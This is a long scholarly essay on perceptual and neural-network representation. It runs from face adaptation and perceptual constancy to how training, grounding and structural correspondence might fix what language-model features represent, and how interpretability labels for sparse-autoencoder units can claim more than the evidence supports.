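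In such experiments, people only have to answer a question about a picture, without describing their experience. They need not even be aware of the first face. *High-Level Face Adaptation Without Awareness* found substantial aftereffects of emotional expression when the first face was completely suppressed from awareness, although such suppression eliminates adaptation to a face's identity.

Susilo, McKone and Edwards (2010), whose design Block describes in detail, tried to measure how much of an aftereffect is specific to faces. The eyes, nose and mouth form a T shape, and moving the eyes up or down changes its proportions just as moving the bar changes those of a letter T. The experimenters could therefore make the same change to a face and to a shape that is otherwise nothing like a face. Participants stared at a face or a T for four seconds, then judged whether a second face or T was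 longer or shorter. Staring at a long shape makes the next one look shorter than it otherwise would.

If people adapt only to shape in general, the aftereffect should transfer fully between faces and Ts, so a long T should affect how a face looks as much as a long face does. If they adapt only to something specific to faces, nothing should transfer. Only 8% of the aftereffect was specific to faces when the faces were upside down, compared with 55% when they were upright. Block concludes that representations of faces as such play a slightly larger role than representations of shape when the faces are upright. He concedes that some low-level difference between upright and upside-down faces, such as which way the eyebrows curve, could also contribute.

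Burge (2014), in *Reply to Block*, argues that the result doesn't support this conclusion. An upright face has many geometrical properties that a T lacks, and if people adapted to those, some of the aftereffect would fail to transfer even if they adapted only to geometry. Burge argues more generally that we can see something as a face only by seeing its shapes. If the representations of shape adapt, whatever depends on them will shift too, including a representation of a face that forms only after perception, in memory or thought. Similarly, a faulty thermometer would alter a doctor's diagnoses, but that would not show that the thermometer represents influenza.

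Block could reply that fearful faces differ in so many details that a purely geometrical explanation would have to list an increasingly odd assortment of properties. Burge answers that the visual system may group many specific shapes under one generic shape, as it perhaps does with the curved and tapering shapes of bananas. Only the existence of faces would explain why we group those particular shapes together, but the visual system would still be representing a shape. Burge also suggests how the two representations could occur separately, which could give Block a second reply. If we convinced someone that a certain arrangement was not a face, she would stop representing it as one but would still represent its shape. This may not help Block, however, because a representation that changes with a person's beliefs could well belong to thought rather than perception.

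Block also replies that thoughts do not seem to adapt. Someone who looks at an ambiguous figure sees it switch every few seconds, partly because of adaptation, but Block knows of no report that people's views of a morally ambiguous situation alternate in this way. He concludes that if people adapt to expressions, their representations of expressions are probably perceptual. This does not answer Burge, who agrees that adaptation is sensory but claims that it also shifts the thoughts we base on it. To answer him, experimenters would have to find out where the adaptation takes place. He notes that the first visual area of the brain adapts only after exposures of at least half a second, while some later areas adapt after 150 milliseconds. Brief exposures could therefore separate adaptation to small local details from adaptation to the overall arrangement, although an overall arrangement is still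 a shape.

Burge thinks the visual system probably does produce some high-level representations, and objects only that adaptation alone cannot show which. Block has since defended the rich view at greater length in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, for causation as well as faces. Even if he is right about both, it wouldn't follow that vision represents pines. Faces matter so much to us that the visual system may treat them as a special case, and Block himself doubts that it represents cultural objects such as teacups.

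### Constancy and distal content

Both sides in the debate about pines assume that vision represents something in the forest rather than on the retina. The main evidence is perceptual constancy, in which a perceptual state stays the same while the retinal input varies. A departing train does not appear to shrink, although its image on the retina does. A sheet of paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room, although it reflects far more light into the eye in the sun. We can test for constancy without asking anyone about their experience, for example by recording from an animal's brain cells, and comparable tests exist for networks.

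Burge uses constancy to distinguish perception from what he calls registration. A state registers something if it is caused by that thing, correlates with it, and has the function of correlating with it. A registering state is neither accurate nor inaccurate, whereas a perceptual state is one or the other and, according to Burge, always involves constancies. The magnets in Dretske's bacteria would presumably register the earth's field without perceiving anything. The 1959 recordings do not show whether the frog's fibres have size constancy, because the objects all moved at roughly the same distance from its eye.

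Burge rejects teleosemantics, but Schulte (2015), in *Perceptual representations*, argues that some of Burge's insights fit a producer-based version of it, like Neander's. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, then uses constancy to explain why perceptual states have distal contents. His main example is a group of cells in the toad's midbrain that respond to small, elongated objects moving in the direction of their length, as worms do, and that usually lead the toad to catch its prey. According to figures quoted in Balthazar's *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, an object one centimetre high causes the response whether its image on the retina is 2 or 32 degrees high, which corresponds to distances of about 29 and just under 2 centimetres.

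Schulte argues that no single retinal pattern normally causes the response. The only cause always present is the object outside, so the toad's visual system has the function of responding to the object and not to any particular retinal pattern. On his theory, the cells' activity therefore represents the object.

This leaves two gaps, which Schulte fills with further conditions. First, some retinal pattern from a long list ("2 degrees high, or 3, or 4 …") is always present, so one could say that the cells represent the whole list. Schulte excludes this by requiring the content to be the most natural (least disjunctive) of the normal causes. Second, there may be suitable causes farther out than the one we want. In his example, certain insects turn red when they eat potassium, and toads evolve to snap at red insects because toads need potassium. Neander's theory seems to imply that the toad's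 signal means "potassium-rich", since the potassium causes the redness that the toad responds to. Schulte wants it to mean "red", so he requires the content to be the most immediate of the equally natural causes.

Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, agrees that a state is more plausibly about a distal thing if many different inputs can produce it, but denies that constancy is essential. Dretske made the more general point in 1986. If an animal can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound, and both lead to the same internal state, then that state is not about the image or the noise in particular. The usual examples of constancy, such as size and brightness, involve only one sense. According to Garson, Schulte's argument is really Dretske's and does not justify limiting the theory to constancy. He acknowledges that Schulte intends his theory only for sensory perception,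 but thinks a more general theory is better if the same reasoning supports it.

Garson also finds the requirement of naturalness ad hoc, because Schulte adds it only to correct a wrong answer given by the rest of his theory. Garson prefers Dretske's appeal to learning, despite Loewer's objection that the list of triggers is complete once the animal dies. A kangaroo rat, for example, can learn new signs of a rattlesnake, such as its smell. Garson argues that content depends on function, and that the rat's mechanism has the function of responding to whatever triggers the rat learns, not to the particular list that one rat happens to acquire. This seems a good answer for the rat, though innate detectors remain a problem. Schulte (2022), in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, argues that Garson's criticisms fail and that the alternative based on Dretske does too.

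Garson's remaining objection concerns the red insects. Asking whether the toad represents redness or potassium assumes that it represents something about the insect. So Schulte's immediacy condition addresses which property the toad represents, and a theory of distal content doesn't have to settle that question. Constancy doesn't settle that question either. It may show that a state is about the tree and not the retina, but the tree's shape is as distal as its being a pine, so constancy of shape doesn't support the rich view.

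Balthazar raises a more serious problem by asking how constancy mechanisms work. He describes an early, deliberately simple model of how we see white and grey, in which two surfaces fill the field of view. Surface A reflects all the light that falls on it, and surface B reflects half. The mechanism classifies whichever surface sends more light to the eye as white and assigns the other a shade relative to it.

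| Light falling on A and B | Light reaching the eye from A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 6 | 6 and 3 | A looks white, B looks mid-grey |
| 3 and 3 | 3 and 1.5 | A looks white, B looks mid-grey |
| 3 and 9 | 3 and 4.5 | B looks white, A looks greyer |

The light halves between the first row and the second, but the result stays the same, so the mechanism achieves constancy. Schulte would say that the state represents whiteness, because no single amount of light at the eye was present both times. But both times the light from A was the brightest in view, which is a single property of the light at the eye, not a list of properties. In the third row, where the lighting is uneven, being white and sending the brightest light no longer coincide, and the state depends on which light is brightest. Schulte can call that an illusion only if he first shows that the state represents whiteness.

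The problem seems to apply to any constancy mechanism. The mechanism has to work from the retinal input, so the inputs that lead to the same state will have something in common. More realistic models of colour vision use more complicated properties than "brightest in view", but they are still properties of the input.

So Schulte has to argue that whiteness is a more natural property than being the brightest thing in view. Balthazar doubts that it is. Being brightest depends on a comparison with other parts of the scene, but that need not make it less natural than whiteness, because the colour of a surface often depends on comparisons too. Many surfaces, for example, absorb light of a certain energy because it matches the gap between two energy levels of their electrons. We could instead identify colour with a surface's disposition to reflect certain proportions of light, but very different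 physical structures can produce the same disposition, which makes it look disjunctive.

Balthazar also points out that constancy can exclude a retinal content only if the animal's ancestors used it. Suppose toads had a mechanism for size constancy, but their prey always appeared at the same distance while natural selection was establishing it. A single image size would then have been present at every successful catch, just as the worm was, so Schulte's argument could not exclude that image size as what the toads represent. Balthazar considers this a minor problem, which Schulte could solve by requiring that the input varied during that period. But then two toads with identical visual systems could differ in what they represent because their ancestors hunted under more or less varied conditions.

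## What could fix content in a trained network

Most of the rules for frogs and toads depend on what happened while natural selection was establishing a mechanism, and nobody recorded it. A neural network's history is its training, in which a program set the network's weights (the numbers by which its neurons multiply their inputs) over weeks or months, using data that the developers chose. If training can give functions to parts of a network, we could in principle look up the history that their content depends on. But a language model's history consists mostly of text, so it may not include the things the text is about.

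### Training as a source of function

Training a language model starts from random weights. The training program feeds the model some text and computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives 0.11. The program then changes each weight slightly in whichever direction would have lowered the loss. This procedure is gradient descent. For a weight *w* on an input to a neuron with activity *z*, the change at one token is

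$$
\Delta w=-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}=-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\cdot\frac{\partial z}{\partial w}
$$

where *L* is the loss and η is a small positive number. The factor ∂*L*/∂*z* is the rate at which the loss would change if the neuron were more active, which depends on what later layers do with its activity. The factor ∂*z*/∂*w* is the rate at which the activity changes with the weight, which depends on what the neuron receives from earlier layers. In the terms of the frog debate, ∂*L*/∂*z* concerns the consumer and ∂*z*/∂*w* concerns the producer.

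Suppose later layers respond to a neuron's activity by raising the probability of "that's not right". When those words follow "Wait" in the training text, more activity would have lowered the loss, so the training program adjusts the weights to make the neuron more active in such contexts. At "Both trains wait nine minutes", more activity would have raised the loss, so the program makes the neuron less active in contexts like that. After many such steps, the neuron is active mainly where its activity improves the prediction, and it is active there because of that effect.

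This looks like a function in the sense the theories need, an effect that explains why selection or learning preserved something. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that it is one in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They acknowledge that mutations are random whereas gradient descent moves weights towards lower loss, but they consider this irrelevant because both processes give a clear sense of a goal. They seem to be right, since whether an effect is a function, on this definition, doesn't depend on how the variants arose. One could object that the program responds to what a slightly different weight would have done, rather than to anything a weight has done. But once the program has changed the weight, the new weight has real effects when the network processes later texts, and further training tends to reverse the change if those effects raise the loss.

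SAE units are a harder case because they belong to the SAE, not the model. Researchers trained the SAE to reconstruct activations, which gives its units the function of indicating something about activations. That content is as proximal as content can be. For a unit to have a function in the model, later layers must have used activity along the unit's direction, and training must have preserved the weights that produce this activity because of that use. Some directions will fail this test and may correlate with something interesting only as a side effect, just as the heart's thump is a side effect of pumping blood.

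Like natural selection, training can't distinguish between candidate contents that always occur together. If every "wait" in the training text had introduced a retraction, the total loss would have been the same whether we sorted the tokens by the word or by the retraction, just as the frog's total fitness was the same for flies and for small dark things. Unlike biologists studying the frog's evolution, though, developers can search the training text for cases where one candidate occurs without the other, and they can train a small model on text without those cases to see whether it develops the same feature.

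Wu (2026) raises a more basic objection in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*. A theory that explains representation by selection for use seems to presuppose a system that already uses its states in a way sensitive to what they are about, which is what the theory was meant to explain. Gradient descent offers a partial reply, because it adjusts producer and consumer together and neither is organised at the start. But this may explain only what Wu calls statistical encoding, in which a network's operations depend on where a state falls in the statistics of the data. Wu considers it a further question whether gradient descent also makes those operations depend on what the state is about.

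### Shea's account and Swampman

The philosopher Nicholas Shea offers a theory of content that covers both animals and machines. Williams (2025) presents it in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* The first step is to identify the system's task. An outcome counts as success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the system's disposition to produce them, whether through natural selection, by contributing to the individual system's survival, or through learning from feedback. The second step is to ask how the system succeeds at the task. It does so by exploiting a relation between its internal states and the world, which may be a correlation or a structural match, and this relation determines the content of those states.

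Gradient descent is learning from feedback, so Shea's theory applies to trained networks without any claim that they evolved. But the theory still makes content depend on history, which leaves it vulnerable to a thought experiment by Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a human being. This "Swampman" has the same internal organisation as the person and behaves the same way, but he is not a product of evolution or learning. If content requires that kind of history, his thoughts are not about anything.

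Shea accepts this result for the moment of creation. As Landau and Keren (2026) explain in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Shea thinks Swampman's states can acquire content once he interacts with his surroundings and learns from feedback. A network would be in a similar position if someone filled a file with random numbers and happened to get exactly the weights of a trained model. (An ordinary copy is different, because its weights result from the original's training.) Shea's reply helps less here, since a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed during use. The randomly generated network would acquire content only if someone trained it further, or perhaps if its users kept it running because its answers were good, which resembles Shea's second process.

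If labels depend on a network's history, "reconsidering" could be the correct label for a feature in the trained model but not for the same feature in an identical network that arose by chance, even though the two would give the same result in every experiment. Nobody will ever encounter such a network, but the example is awkward if we want labels only to predict what a model will do. A defender of history-based labels can reply that labels also have to distinguish success from error, and that the chance network doesn't yet have any task at which it could fail.

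### The word, its use or the world

When a feature in a text-only model is active at "Warsaw", it could represent the word "Warsaw", the way people use the word, or the city. Only the word is in the model's input. A producer rule like Neander's limits content to what the producer responds to, so it seems to favour the word. For some tasks, such as spelling "Warsaw", the later layers also need only the word.

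For other tasks the word alone is not enough, but the loss suggests that the pattern of its use is enough. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that the news spreads slowly, so most people still complete "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A model trained only on next-token prediction and not retrained after the move would also continue with "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name the capital, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict the next word, which is the only success its training measured.

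A thought experiment by Bender and Koller supports the same conclusion. A very intelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns which signals tend to follow which, until it can take the place of one of the speakers. It can reply plausibly to a message about coconuts, but it has never encountered a coconut, and Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot connect the signal with the object. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a sufficiently capable octopus could form hypotheses about what produces the messages, as scientists do about things too small to see. They admit that there is little direct evidence that language models do this.

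There is also a case that the feature represents the city itself. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out that most people have never been in contact with enriched uranium but can still think about it, because they learned about it from others. They argue that a language model is one more link in such a chain of testimony. Williams notes that people often use words when the things they stand for are absent, past or imaginary, which is a difficulty for theories that rely on correlation. This weakens the correlation between "coconut" and coconuts, though the same problem affects human hearsay.

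Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, give such chains a larger role. Their imaginary neural network, SmartCredit, gives a mortgage applicant a credit score of 550. They argue that nothing in its weights makes the number a credit score, any more than the paper in a banknote makes it worth a dollar. In their view, content depends largely on a system's history and its relations to its surroundings and society. One model for this is Saul Kripke's theory of names, on which I can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman even if I know almost nothing about him, because I got the name from people whose use of it goes back to him.

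In Kripke's theory, speakers intend to use a name as others did, but SmartCredit has no such intentions. Cappelen and Dever therefore want to remove the specifically human parts of theories like his. They decide what to remove by asking which theory of content would give us, the interpreters, the most knowledge. They apply this approach to a system's outputs and leave its internal states for later. History and society can't fully explain what a model's features represent, because all the features share the same makers, training data and users. If two features differ in content, something about their roles inside the model must also matter. Cappelen and Dever can accept this, since they deny only that internal facts alone settle content.

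Another argument for contents about the world is based on the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network to predict these people's preferences. They then adjust the language model to score higher with that network. The instructions to raters often mention truthfulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that RLHF gives a model the function of producing true statements, so that a false statement can be a misrepresentation. Williams agrees that RLHF can create this kind of task, because whether an answer is appropriate affects which dispositions the training preserves.

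But raters can only reward answers they believe. In the weeks after Poland's imaginary move, raters who had not heard the news would still prefer "Warsaw". So one could say that RLHF selects for answers that raters accept rather than true ones, the same problem as with the frog's flies and dark specks. A defender could reply that acceptance is only a means to truth, since developers use raters because they are usually right. The argument that training selects for truth is stronger for mathematics, where a program can check the final answer.

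*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) discusses Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument and questions whether reference to the world deserves such priority. Even without RLHF, a model might represent the world as a means of predicting text. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. In a similar example from Williams, a model has to continue a text by someone who knows little geography. It might first represent a country's real capital and then compute a likely mistake, or it might go directly from one set of word statistics to another. Knowing that its task is prediction doesn't tell us which it does. The answer could also vary between features, so there may be no single answer for language models as a whole.

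### Structural correspondence

One way to look for contents beyond the text is to compare the arrangement of a model's internal states with the arrangement of things in the world. There is a structural correspondence between them if we can pair each internal state with an external item so that whenever two states stand in a certain relation, such as being close together, the paired items stand in a corresponding relation, such as being similar in colour. Williams describes a study by Abdou and colleagues, who found a modest but statistically significant correspondence of this kind between colours and the activations that colour words produce in text-trained models.

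Such correspondences are too common to fix content by themselves, because with enough freedom in choosing the pairs and relations, we can map almost anything onto anything. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, which involves two conditions:

- **Causal sensitivity:** later processing must respond to the internal relation. Brain cells may differ slightly in colour, and we might find a mapping from their hues to objects nearby, but nothing in the brain responds to the hues.
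- **Success relevance:** the system must do better at its task because the correspondence holds. Distances between states in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would not help the frog.

Williams describes experiments by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick that give some evidence for causal sensitivity. They found that certain layers of a model get from a country to its capital by adding a particular list of numbers to the activations. When they took the list for Poland and added it to the activations for China, the model favoured "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, so this addition is at most part of the mechanism.

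Success relevance is harder to show, because the statistics of text also reflect the world. A model's arrangement of colour words may match the colours only because it matches how people use the words. Williams proposes an experiment to separate the two. "Sydney" may well occur with "Australia" more often than "Canberra" does, and "Lagos" with "Nigeria" more often than "Abuja" does. Researchers could adjust the activations to fit the real capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the word statistics instead, and compare the effects. The adjustment that improves performance more should show which correspondence the model exploits. For a model trained only to predict text, better performance means giving higher probabilities to the words that come next. After RLHF, it can also mean giving true answers.

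Chen and colleagues did something close to this. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of two models, then pushed the activations away from a city's true coordinates. The models' answers about which country the city was in became much less accurate. Pushing the activations towards the true coordinates helped only slightly. Williams argues that, because the models were trained only on prediction, the experimenters should have measured how probable the answers were, not whether they were true. Williams also points out that they did not test the rival correspondence with word statistics, which might have mattered as much or more.

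Goldstein and Levinstein draw a more confident conclusion from similar evidence. They argue that the internal states of language models meet five conditions taken from different theories of representation: the states carry information about the world, affect the output, support reasoning that makes sense of the world, mirror the structure of what they represent and result from a selection process. For the reasoning condition, they mention a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face). It first memorised examples, then switched to a general method equivalent to adding angles on a circle. This is good evidence against the view that such networks only memorise. But the five conditions mainly concern whether a network represents anything, and Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that structure alone doesn't settle what a state refers to.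 A feature could meet all five conditions while "Warsaw the word" and "Warsaw the city" both remained possible labels.

### Similarity between models

If networks with different designs and training data develop the same internal arrangement, this might be a sign that they represent the same thing, the world. In the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues (2024) propose that models are converging in this way as they grow, because there is a single reality for them to approximate. To compare two models, they give both the same inputs and measure, within each model, how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs. The models are aligned if the pairs that are similar in one are also similar in the other. Huh and colleagues report that alignment increases as models become larger and more capable, even between text models and image models.

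Landau and Keren reply that alignment cannot fix content, because it has the same weakness as correlation. Suppose one network represents flies and another represents small dark things, and both process a thousand photographs of a pond in which every small dark thing is a fly. The networks could group the photographs identically and be perfectly aligned. Alignment also doesn't identify which activations are errors, so it doesn't solve the disjunction problem.

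The agreement between text and image models is the most interesting evidence, since shared words in the training data can't explain it. It suggests that both kinds of data contain information about the same world. But each model could still represent only the patterns in its own data, and those patterns would match because they have a common cause. Landau and Keren allow for a modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produced their data. They object to inferring the structure of reality from this convergence.

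The measurements are also in dispute. According to Landau and Keren, Gröger and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of possible accidental correlations grows with model size. When they corrected for this, many of the earlier results disappeared. Some local alignment remained, and they call their more limited conclusion "Aristotelian". Landau and Keren recommend studying what activations do for a model in particular tasks and which later parts of the model use them.

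### The "wait" unit under three rules

No published experiment has settled the content of a "wait" unit in this way, so this example is invented. The unit is equally active at "wait" in worked solutions whether the preceding step is right or wrong. Its activity makes later layers rely less on the last result.

Under a producer rule, a unit's content is whatever training made the earlier layers respond to. They respond to the word and to the kind of text around it, but not to whether the step was wrong, so the content is "the word 'wait' in a worked solution". The rule also has difficulty with anything that comes after the word, because a language model of this kind computes its activations at each token from that token and the earlier ones. A retraction that follows "wait" therefore cannot have caused the unit's activity there. Neander's theory has the same problem with thoughts about tomorrow,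 since tomorrow's events cannot have caused them.

Under a consumer rule, the content is whatever had to be true for the later layers' response to be useful. If they acquired the response while the model was learning to predict text, it lowered the loss when the writer went on to take back a step, so the content is "a retraction is coming". If they acquired it later, when a program was rewarding correct final answers, it helped when the last result was wrong, so the content is "the last result is wrong", which is not among the original four labels. In the model that Kou and colleagues tested, "wait" followed about a quarter of the correct openings, and a unit with this content would be wrong in all of those cases. Developers could find out which content applies by checking whether a copy of the model from before the reward training already had the response.

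A structural rule can't assign content to the unit alone, because one item has no arrangement. We have to compare it with other features, such as those for "stay", "therefore" and "let me check". "Wait" should be close to "stay" if their arrangement follows general word use, but closer to "let me check" if it follows the steps of an argument. Researchers could adjust the activations towards each arrangement in turn, as Williams proposes for capitals, and see which change improves the model's performance more.

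| Rule | Content in the invented case | "Wait" after a correct step | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producer | The word "wait" in a worked solution | No error | The unit is more active after wrong steps |
| Consumer | A retraction is coming, or the last result is wrong | An error if the content is "the last result is wrong" | Later layers use the unit only to copy or spell the word |
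| Structural | A step in an argument or a pattern of word use | Depends on which arrangement the model exploits | The other arrangement improves performance more |

According to the process label, the unit represents the model's own reconsidering. This is also possible under a producer rule, because earlier layers could detect a conflict between a written result and one the model has computed. It would be hard to establish by observation alone, since a given text normally leads to the same activations every time. An experimenter would have to create or remove the conflict inside the model while keeping the text the same.

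The producer and consumer rules can come to assign the same content. If relying less on a correct result usually made the model's predictions or answers worse, training would tend to make the unit less active after correct steps, provided that the earlier layers could distinguish these from wrong ones. The unit would come to respond to what the later layers need, and both rules could give "the last result is wrong". Developers can use saved copies of the model to compute whether slightly more activity after correct steps would have helped or hurt. If it would have hurt but the unit stayed active there, the earlier layers may have been unable to detect the mistake, just as the frog's retina can't detect nutrients. If it would have made little difference, training didn't push the earlier layers to separate the two cases.

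## How labels come to claim too much

To label a feature, researchers usually collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for a pattern these share, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes. They usually don't look at the feature's training history or at what later layers do with it. A person or a program then turns the pattern into a phrase, and often checks the phrase against further inputs before publishing it. At each of these steps, the label can become deeper than the evidence supports.

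### Reading the strongest examples

Feucht and Bau, in their course notes *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), trace the method to Dumitru Erhan, who in 2009 proposed understanding a neuron by finding the input that maximises its activity. Later work on image networks considered only the parts of images where a neuron's activity was in its top 1%. Lettvin and colleagues had begun the same way with the frog, but then varied the stimulus.

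Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the sentences that most activate a neuron can be misleading about what it represents. BERT is a language model from 2018 whose last layer gives 768 activations that can serve as a summary of a sentence. The team gave BERT 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, Wikipedia passages used for question answering, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. Among the Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of a song. In the question-answering passages, the top sentences began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, they described a character taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. A researcher who had seen only the Quora questions could have published a label describing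 the neuron as being about songs.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set had a pattern. Each set contained either the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction in activation space, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from but not whether they were top examples or random ones.

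| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The patterns were mostly real, since annotators rarely agreed on one in random sentences. But random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is no evidence that BERT uses the neuron to represent anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest out in almost any direction tend to be similar to each other. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the group of similar sentences farthest out in a given direction changes from one collection to the next. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns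 per neuron across the four collections.

Comparing how strongly each collection activates the neuron often wouldn't show which one to trust, because the top-ten activations from two collections covered overlapping ranges in 38% of comparisons. It is better to look at the neuron's whole range of activity. For about 2% of pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activity increased, in all four collections. This is far more than chance would produce, but many of the words were ones like "can", "is" and "was", which would make much less interesting labels than "songs".

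These were ordinary neurons, and researchers developed SAEs partly because such neurons are hard to label. But labels for SAE units also fit the strongest examples best. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that labels predicted the units' activity significantly less well on random text fragments than on a mix of random and top fragments. On random fragments, they still did better than labels for the alternatives to SAEs that it tested. Some of the drop may be statistical, because the scores were correlations, which tend to fall when activity varies less.

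### How automatic labels get their scores

An SAE can have tens of thousands of units or more, so language models now write most of the labels. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical procedure. One model, the explainer, reads up to 15 of the texts that most strongly activate a unit and writes a short description as its label. Another model, the scorer, receives the label and 100 test texts, of which 50 activate the unit at varying strengths and 50 are random texts that don't. The scorer predicts which texts activate the unit, and the label's score is the share of correct predictions.

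If *r* is the share of activating texts that fit the label and *b* is the share of non-activating texts that fit it, a perfect scorer gives

$$
\text{score}=\frac{r+(1-b)}{2}
$$

A label that fits every activating text and 4% of the others therefore scores 98%. The formula does not include how often the unit is active. If the unit activates on only one text in 10,000, only about one in 400 of the texts that fit the label will activate it, but the score is still 98%.

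Random texts are easy negatives because they rarely resemble the texts that activate the unit. For example, a hypothetical unit might be active only at the word "wait" in worked solutions. The fifty activating texts are solutions in which the writer says "wait" and goes back over a step. The random texts are recipes, news and so on, though two contain worked mathematics. The last column replaces the random texts with fifty solutions without "wait", and in half of these the writer reconsiders a step in other words.

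| Label | Score with random texts | Score with similar texts |
|---|---|---|
| The word "wait" in a worked solution | 100% | 100% |
| Reconsidering an earlier step | 100% | 75% |
| Mathematical reasoning | 98% | 50% |

When the comparison texts are random, the scores give no reason to prefer the label about the word to the one about reconsidering, and little reason to prefer either to the one about mathematics in general. The explainer may also have trouble choosing among them. *Group-SAE* (2024) describes a version in which the explainer is given ten activating texts and ten random ones, and any of the three labels would explain the difference between the two sets.

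This kind of scoring is called detection. Two other methods look at individual tokens. In simulation, the scorer predicts how active the unit is at each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In fuzzing, the scorer sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. The prompt in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example with a label about the "tight end" position in American football. One text has "tight end" marked, while another, about football coaches, has "about" and "men" marked. A label that names only a topic will do badly in fuzzing if it doesn't indicate which tokens to expect. But fuzzing is less useful for choosing between the labels "wait" and "reconsidering", because a scorer with either label would accept a marked "wait" and reject a marked "the".

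Sometimes the explainer's instructions rule out a minimal label. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, compare ordinary SAEs, which encode one token at a time, with new types that encode activations averaged over a passage. They ask the explainer for a topic, domain, style, intent or discourse function, and tell it "Do not search for a trigger token". They wanted descriptions of whole passages so they could compare all the SAEs on the same task. But if a unit responds to a single word, an explainer that follows this prompt cannot give it the correct label.

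The scores are also unstable. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 units in each of two models while varying the source of the texts, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of the labels. For detection, simulation and another method called purity, the ten best-scoring units in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance, or less. Detection was the most stable method overall, but lasting differences between units accounted for only about 18% of the variation in its scores across draws in one model and 7% in the other.

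This matters for published examples because researchers naturally show units with high scores. If they score many units once and pick the best, some will have scored high by chance because of the examples used. Van der Ben and colleagues also found that the explainer's descriptions stayed similar even when the scores changed a lot, so getting the same label twice doesn't show that its score is reliable. They tested only whether scores are consistent, and a consistent score could still favour broad labels, as the formula above does.

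### Contrast sets with more than one contrast

Researchers looking for a property such as reasoning, sentiment or deception often start with two sets of texts, one with the property and one without. They choose the units whose average activity differs most between the sets and name those units after the property.

With so many units to choose from, some will respond differently to two kinds of text by chance. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with SAEs whose encoder directions they fixed at random values, so that training could not determine which kinds of text each unit responds to. They picked the best single unit for each of several distinctions, such as between positive and negative reviews or between programming languages. At one setting, these units averaged 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for a fully trained SAE and 50% for guessing.

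Statistical methods can reduce such accidents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared 512 very active units with artificial copies that had similar correlations with the other units but no connection of their own to the sentiment of a film review. Only 129 units outperformed their copies by enough to pass a test designed to keep false discoveries to about 10%. The study is small and models the units' activity with a bell curve, which is a poor fit for units that are usually at zero.

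Even a perfect test of this kind would rule out only chance. Favourable reviews contain "wonderful" more often than unfavourable ones, so a unit that detects that word would pass, and its discoverer could still call it a sentiment feature. Two sets of texts that differ in a property usually differ in wording too, and collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't separate the two.

The link that Kou and colleagues found between "wait" and errors shows how large this effect can be. In the model they tested, the word was 48 percentage points more common after openings with an error than after those without. Suppose we used these continuations to look for a unit that represents noticing an error. A unit that responded only to "wait" would show the same 48-point difference. A unit that detected 40% of errors and never gave a false alarm would show a difference of only 40 points. If we chose the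 unit with the larger difference, we would mislabel the "wait" unit as an error detector. The candidate reasoning feature that turned out to track a "First, I need to" style is a real example of a label that was too deep.

Wang and colleagues provide further evidence. They had a language model write passages containing five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking (revising an earlier choice). For each SAE and each kind of reasoning, they chose a unit that was active more often on passages of that kind than on passages of the other kinds or on ordinary text. Comparing the five kinds with each other was sensible, because otherwise they might have found units that only respond to a language model's prose.

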